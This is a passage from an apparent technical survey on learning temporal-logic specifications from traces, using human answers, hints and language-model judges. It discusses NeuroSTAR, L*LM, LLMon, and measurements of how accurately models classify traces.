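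The learner can use the same measure to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that the learner should stop once the penalty for even the best question exceeds that question's value. When one of two formulas is 99% likely, the remaining uncertainty is only 0.08 bit, so even a perfect answer adds little information.

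The later paper *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses people's comparisons to personalise vibration feedback. Users report how confident they are in each answer, and the method gives more weight to the comparisons they are more confident about.

All of this depends on a model of how people answer. Bıyık and colleagues assume that choices get easier as the difference in preference grows, and they acknowledge that an inaccurate model limits the method. Nobody has yet measured how accurately people judge traces depending on length, the number of propositions or how unfamiliar the situation is, so a real tool would have to guess figures like the 60% and 95% in the example.

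### Hints about the reason

Roy and Huang take a more direct approach to the gap between a verdict and its reason, by letting the learner ask what is wrong. There are five general questions, which the user answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure":

- Does anything happen that should not happen?
- Is something required missing?
- Do any events happen in the wrong order?
- Is any task left unfinished?
- Does anything happen too often or not often enough?

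Each "yes" suggests a family of formulas, such as F deliver or G(pickup → F deliver) for "something is missing". A follow-up question asks for the requirement itself. The learner needs it as a formula that every acceptable trace satisfies. In the robot example, the user answers that a delivery should follow a pickup, which is translated into A. The user wants B, but the hint is still correct because B implies A. The session that ended after 16 labelled traces used this hint, and the learner needed 20 without it.

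The learner can use hints to rank the candidates, comparing the suggested formulas first, or to prune them. A pruning learner searches only the suggested formulas and widens the search only if none of them fits the labels. Roy and Huang tested both uses with a simulated user. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, the results were:

| Hint | Labelled traces, any trace allowed | Labelled traces, environments | Successful runs |
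|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.2 | 12.5 | 100 of 100; 80 of 80 |
| correct type, ranking | 16.0 | 12.4 | 100 of 100; 80 of 80 |
| correct type, pruning | 14.6 | 10.5 | 100 of 100; 80 of 80 |
| incorrect type, ranking | 15.7 | 12.6 | 100 of 100; 80 of 80 |
| incorrect type, pruning | 13.7 | 8.8 | 74 of 100; 43 of 80 |
| incorrect requirement, pruning | 15.1 | not reported | 58 of 100 |

Correct pruning hints reduced the number of labelled traces by about two per session, or 10% on unrestricted traces and 16% in environments. Incorrect hints lowered the success rate to between 54% and 74%. They also shortened sessions, because the learner settled on a wrong formula that fitted the labels. A user would have no reason to suspect a problem in such a session.

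Some of these failures were harmless. In one, the target was G F a, the incorrect requirement was F a, and the learner returned F G a, which differs from the target only on the empty trace. Roy and Huang don't report how many failures were of this kind.

Ranking hints hardly changed the number of questions, and they did no harm when the learner compared every rival. They were more useful when it compared only three rivals per round. In environments with that limit, correct ranking hints raised the number of successful runs from 40 to 64 of 80, and incorrect ones raised it to 45. Ranking is safer for a real user, whose hints may be wrong, because pruning saves only about two traces and can discard the right formula.

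No one knows how often people would give wrong hints. The simulated user gave either accurate hints or deliberately false ones, and answered "unsure" when none of the five types matched its target. Roy and Huang assumed that the follow-up answers had already been translated into formulas. In practice, a language model might translate them, and a sentence such as "deliver after every pickup" would bring back the ambiguity that the traces were meant to resolve.

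## Language models as judges of distinguishing traces

A language model can judge traces against a written requirement in place of a person, and it can answer far more questions than a person would. NeuroSTAR, a translation tool built by Saha and colleagues, can give a model up to 80 traces in a single round when the requirement is long. But unlike a simulated user, the model has to judge from the text without the target formula, and the text may be unclear or incomplete.

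### Revising formulas instead of deleting them

NeuroSTAR translates English into LTLf, using a fixed list of propositions with English descriptions. Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each write one formula at a low temperature and one at a high temperature, for four formulas in total. Temperature controls how much a model's output varies. A program checks the syntax and propositions of each formula and sends faulty ones back for repair.

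For each formula, NeuroSTAR then builds two difference automata. One accepts the traces that only this formula accepts, and the other accepts the traces that it rejects but at least one other formula accepts. On the standard benchmarks, the tool takes up to five traces of at most five steps from each automaton, chosen to cover as many of its transitions as possible. A judge model uses the requirement to decide whether the formula should keep accepting each trace from the first automaton and start accepting each trace from the second. The design allows a panel of judges to vote, but Kimi K2.5 was the only judge in the experiments.

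Each generator rewrites its formula after receiving the verdicts on it, the judge's reasons and all four formulas without the models' names. Verdicts never delete a formula, and because the generators revise their formulas, the right one can appear even if no generator wrote it in the first round, which is impossible in a loop that only eliminates candidates. The process stops when all the formulas are equivalent. It also stops when at least three of them need few corrections and the most central of these, the one closest to the others, is close to at least one of them. The tool then returns the central formula.

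This rule can return a formula that conflicts with the judge's verdicts. Suppose a requirement clearly means B = G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), but three generators produce A = G(pickup → F deliver) and only the fourth produces B. No formula accepts a trace that all the others reject, because A appears three times and accepts every trace that B does. NeuroSTAR therefore never queries the judge about removing a trace from A. It queries the judge only about adding traces such as {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} to B, and the judge correctly answers no. None of the four formulas needs a correction, so by the published rules the tool returns A.

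The opposite mistake would be corrected. If the requirement means A and three generators write B, each of the three gets feedback to add the missing traces. NeuroSTAR is therefore better at loosening strict formulas than at tightening loose ones, unless only one generator made the mistake. Each model runs twice, though, so two generators may well share the same loose reading of a sentence. Sending every rejected trace to every generator whose formula accepts it would fix this.

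### Cleaner benchmarks and smaller gains

Before testing NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues audited four datasets used in earlier work. They found eighteen pairs of sentence and formula in which the formula was wrong, trivial, or changed meaning on finite traces. In one dataset, 76% of the test pairs also appeared in the training data. Other sentences were ambiguous. One mentions two places and then tells the robot to "proceed to enter and remain there", without saying which place "there" is.

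Saha and colleagues removed the faulty and duplicated pairs. They also made stricter versions of two datasets, ConfoNL and SynthNL, by rewording seven sentences and removing 60 pairs whose meaning depends on how literally one takes words such as "first". The scores below are the percentages of formulas equivalent to the reference formula. AdaRule, the best earlier method, learns translation guidelines from training examples. The plain prompting score is the average for NeuroSTAR's own generators, each prompted once.

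| Dataset | AdaRule | Plain prompting | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL | 77.6 | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| SynthNL | 78.9 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| SpecNL | 92.9 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| LangNL | 94.1 | 89.7 | 94.1 |
| ConfoNL, strict version | 88.1 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| SynthNL, strict version | 81.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |

The reported gain of 8 to 18 percentage points is NeuroSTAR's lead over AdaRule in the last two rows. Plain prompting is a better baseline for testing whether the judged traces help, because it uses the same models and the same number of examples. NeuroSTAR's results range from 0.7 points below plain prompting to 5.4 points above it. The strict versions contain only 84 and 49 pairs, so NeuroSTAR's lead there is two or three formulas in one and about one in the other. Some of that lead may come from having four formulas to choose from. Saha and colleagues did not test a version without the judge.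 A version that returned the most central formula from the first round would show how much the verdicts add.

The two SynthNL rows also show how NeuroSTAR handles ambiguity. If both rows score the same outputs, the percentages imply these numbers of correct formulas:

| SynthNL pairs | AdaRule | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| 49 unambiguous | 40 | 49 |
| 46 ambiguous | 35 | 23 |

NeuroSTAR made no mistakes on sentences with one clear meaning, but it matched the reference only half the time on sentences with two. AdaRule did better on the ambiguous pairs because its training examples showed that the references in this dataset usually follow the loose reading, whereas NeuroSTAR's generators and judge were given only five examples.

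### The Virginia driving code

Saha and colleagues also ran NeuroSTAR on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code that have no reference formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the list of 352 propositions. The formulas converged for 107 sections, but one of them was always true, which left 106 to review. For each of these, two of the researchers looked at a shortest trace that violates the formula and decided whether it also breaks the law. If they disagreed, a third researcher also judged the trace. In 89 sections, or 84%, the majority was sure that the trace broke the law.

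A correct formula will pass this check, but an incorrect one can pass too, because the check can't detect that a formula permits too much. If the delivery robot's owner wants B and the tool returns A, the shortest trace that violates A is {pickup}, which also violates B, so A would pass.

One of the published formulas has this kind of fault. The law requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. In outline, the formula is

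G(emergency vehicle approaching, no officer directing traffic → F(pulled over until it has passed)).

Saha and colleagues use F for "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", but F sets no deadline. The formula accepts a trace in which the driver ignores the ambulance and pulls over only after it has gone. The shortest violating trace has one step, in which the ambulance approaches and the car has not pulled over when the trace ends. A reviewer could reasonably call that trace a violation and never discover that the formula lacks a deadline.

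The most common failure that Saha and colleagues describe came from the list of propositions. One section defines aggressive driving through several offences, including speeding and following too closely. The list had only one proposition for aggressive driving, so the formula became "never drive aggressively". The list often lacked propositions for distances, speeds and named roads too. Every generator uses the same list, so no distinguishing trace can show what is missing from it.

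### Who decides in LLMon and L\*LM

*The Power of Reframing* (2026) presents LLMon, a tool that writes monitors, which are programs that watch a running system and report whether it meets a requirement. Users can describe new temporal operators in their own words. A language model rewords each description in several ways and writes code for each version, and LLMon searches for traces on which the resulting monitors disagree. It uses the comparison to describe the alternatives in words and has the user pick one, instead of having a model judge the traces.

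For example, a user might define "shortly after" as "within three steps". One monitor could start counting at the pickup step and another at the next step, so only the second would accept a delivery exactly three steps after the pickup. A description that mentions this case would make the choice clear, but a vaguer one could be as ambiguous as the original definition, so showing the trace as well would be safer.

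L\*LM, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, combines a model's answers with demonstrations. In the main experiment, a robot moves around a grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. The user tells it to avoid lava and eventually recharge, but forgets to mention that a wet robot must dry off first. In one of the two demonstrations, wind blows the robot into water, and it detours to a drying tile before recharging.

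A SAT solver finds two small automata that fit the examples so far, and the model judges a sequence of tiles that separates them. A second program asks which extra examples would make the demonstrations less surprising. The detour makes little sense if a wet robot may recharge, so the program can propose "water, then recharge" as an unacceptable sequence. After a fixed number of rounds, L\*LM returns the automaton with the lowest value of

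−log(probability of the demonstrations, given the automaton) + λ × (size of the automaton),

where λ sets how much size counts. The model's answers influence which automata the learner considers, but the demonstrations and the size decide among them.

The search needed both the language model and the demonstrations. Without the language model, it never found an automaton that scored as well as the correct one. Even when the text stated all three rules, the search still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. Leaving out the drying rule made little difference to the SAT-based learner, because it could infer the rule from the demonstrations. Many runs ended with the correct automaton, and others with one that was nearly indistinguishable from it in that environment.

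| Tool | Who judges the traces | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSTAR | a language model | closeness among formulas that need few corrections |
| LLMon | no separate judge | the user's choice among descriptions |
| L\*LM | a language model | fit to the demonstrations, and size |

### How well models classify traces

Danso and colleagues gave seven models an LTL formula and a trace, and asked whether the trace satisfies the formula. A brief prompt only outlined the task, a detailed one explained the grammar and meaning of LTL, and a third presented the task as Python code. Averaged over three ways of prompting, the accuracies were:

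| Model | Brief | Detailed | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 51% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 61% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 69% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 72% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not tested | not tested | 99% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Danso and colleagues conclude that the Python prompt helps substantially, but the two models tested with both the detailed and Python prompts did worse with Python. The high Python average comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest Gemini model in the table, which was tested only with that prompt. All seven models are now old. The jump from Gemini 1.5 to 2.5 suggests that following a short trace is no longer the main difficulty for a model judge.

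The models were slightly better at recognising violating traces than satisfying ones, the reverse of what Siu and colleagues found in people. The designer of a tool that used both people and models as judges could not assume that they make the same mistakes.

The Danso experiment also did not measure the hardest part of the judge's job in NeuroSTAR or L\*LM, which is working out what an English sentence implies for a particular trace. If the judge is given a formula instead of a sentence, no language model is needed, because a short program can check the trace correctly every time.

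The closest evidence comes from L\*LM's preliminary test, in which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo about seven simple languages often used to test automata learners. Error rates ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%. A sample session with Mixtral-8x7B, published with the 2024 version of L\*LM, shows one way such errors could arise. The model correctly accepted "recharge, then water", but it checked only that the robot had recharged. With the same check, it would also accept a route through lava.

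### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Repeating a question does not correct a language model's systematic errors. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 30 times whether each of several binary strings was a multiple of three. For some strings, it was wrong more than half the time, and in such cases taking a majority vote makes a wrong answer more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is right only about 2% of the time.

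Better prompts helped more. On languages described in English, GPT-4o answered 15.6% of questions wrongly when it replied directly and 6.8% when it reasoned first. The rate fell to 4.4% when it also checked its reasoning, and to 1.3% when it wrote a single program to answer every question. Even then, the classic L\* algorithm, which treats every answer as correct, learned only 68% of the automata exactly. The algorithm by Chen and colleagues learned 93%, but it relies on a source of counterexamples that is never wrong, which NeuroSTAR doesn't have.

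A program that answers every question is also a formalisation of the requirement, so if the model misunderstood the sentence when it wrote the program, every verdict will repeat the misunderstanding. L\*LM's experiments with such programs never produced an adequate automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found that the model made a superficial decision about the trace and spent most of its reasoning on the code.

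NeuroSTAR is particularly exposed to shared errors because Kimi K2.5 is both the judge and two of the four generators. Suppose Kimi reads a sentence as A when the writer meant B, and Gemini correctly produces B. The judge will then call for Gemini's formula to be changed to accept traces that the writer would reject. If all four generators make the same mistake, there is no distinguishing trace for the judge to assess. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because, in their tests, the generators were much more often right together than wrong together. That result is reassuring for short, clear sentences like those in the benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence for legal text, where there were no reference formulas to reveal a shared mistake.

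A judge from a different model family would help with errors peculiar to one model, but not where the same wording misleads every model.

### Translation errors and unstated intentions

The case for a model judge is strongest when the text makes clear which traces are allowed and the generator has only written the formula badly. Danso and colleagues found that the main fault in translations was misplaced temporal operators. A model can make that mistake and still recognise that the sentence forbids a concrete trace it is shown. Saha and colleagues use a judge for much the same reason.

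A language model judge cannot recover an intention that the writer left out. Suppose a robot's owner writes "deliver everything you pick up". This leaves open whether the robot may collect a second object before it delivers the first. The owner can judge the trace {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} by what they want, but a model has to guess, perhaps from what delivery robots usually do. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues expect common sense to sometimes fill such gaps correctly, but warn that it may mislead when a rule is subtle or counterintuitive. In their experiment, the demonstrations supplied the missing rule.

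A system could combine the two kinds of judge by letting the model answer whatever the text settles and sending the rest to the person. The traces that L\*LM skips because its model answers "unsure" are the ones most worth showing to the person. But a model's output doesn't always flag uncertainty. Before L\*LM included the "unsure" option, its model's reasoning often expressed uncertainty, yet the model gave a verdict anyway. Adding the option reduced wrong answers by at most 10% in the preliminary test, so the person would still never see many of the questions that the model got wrong.
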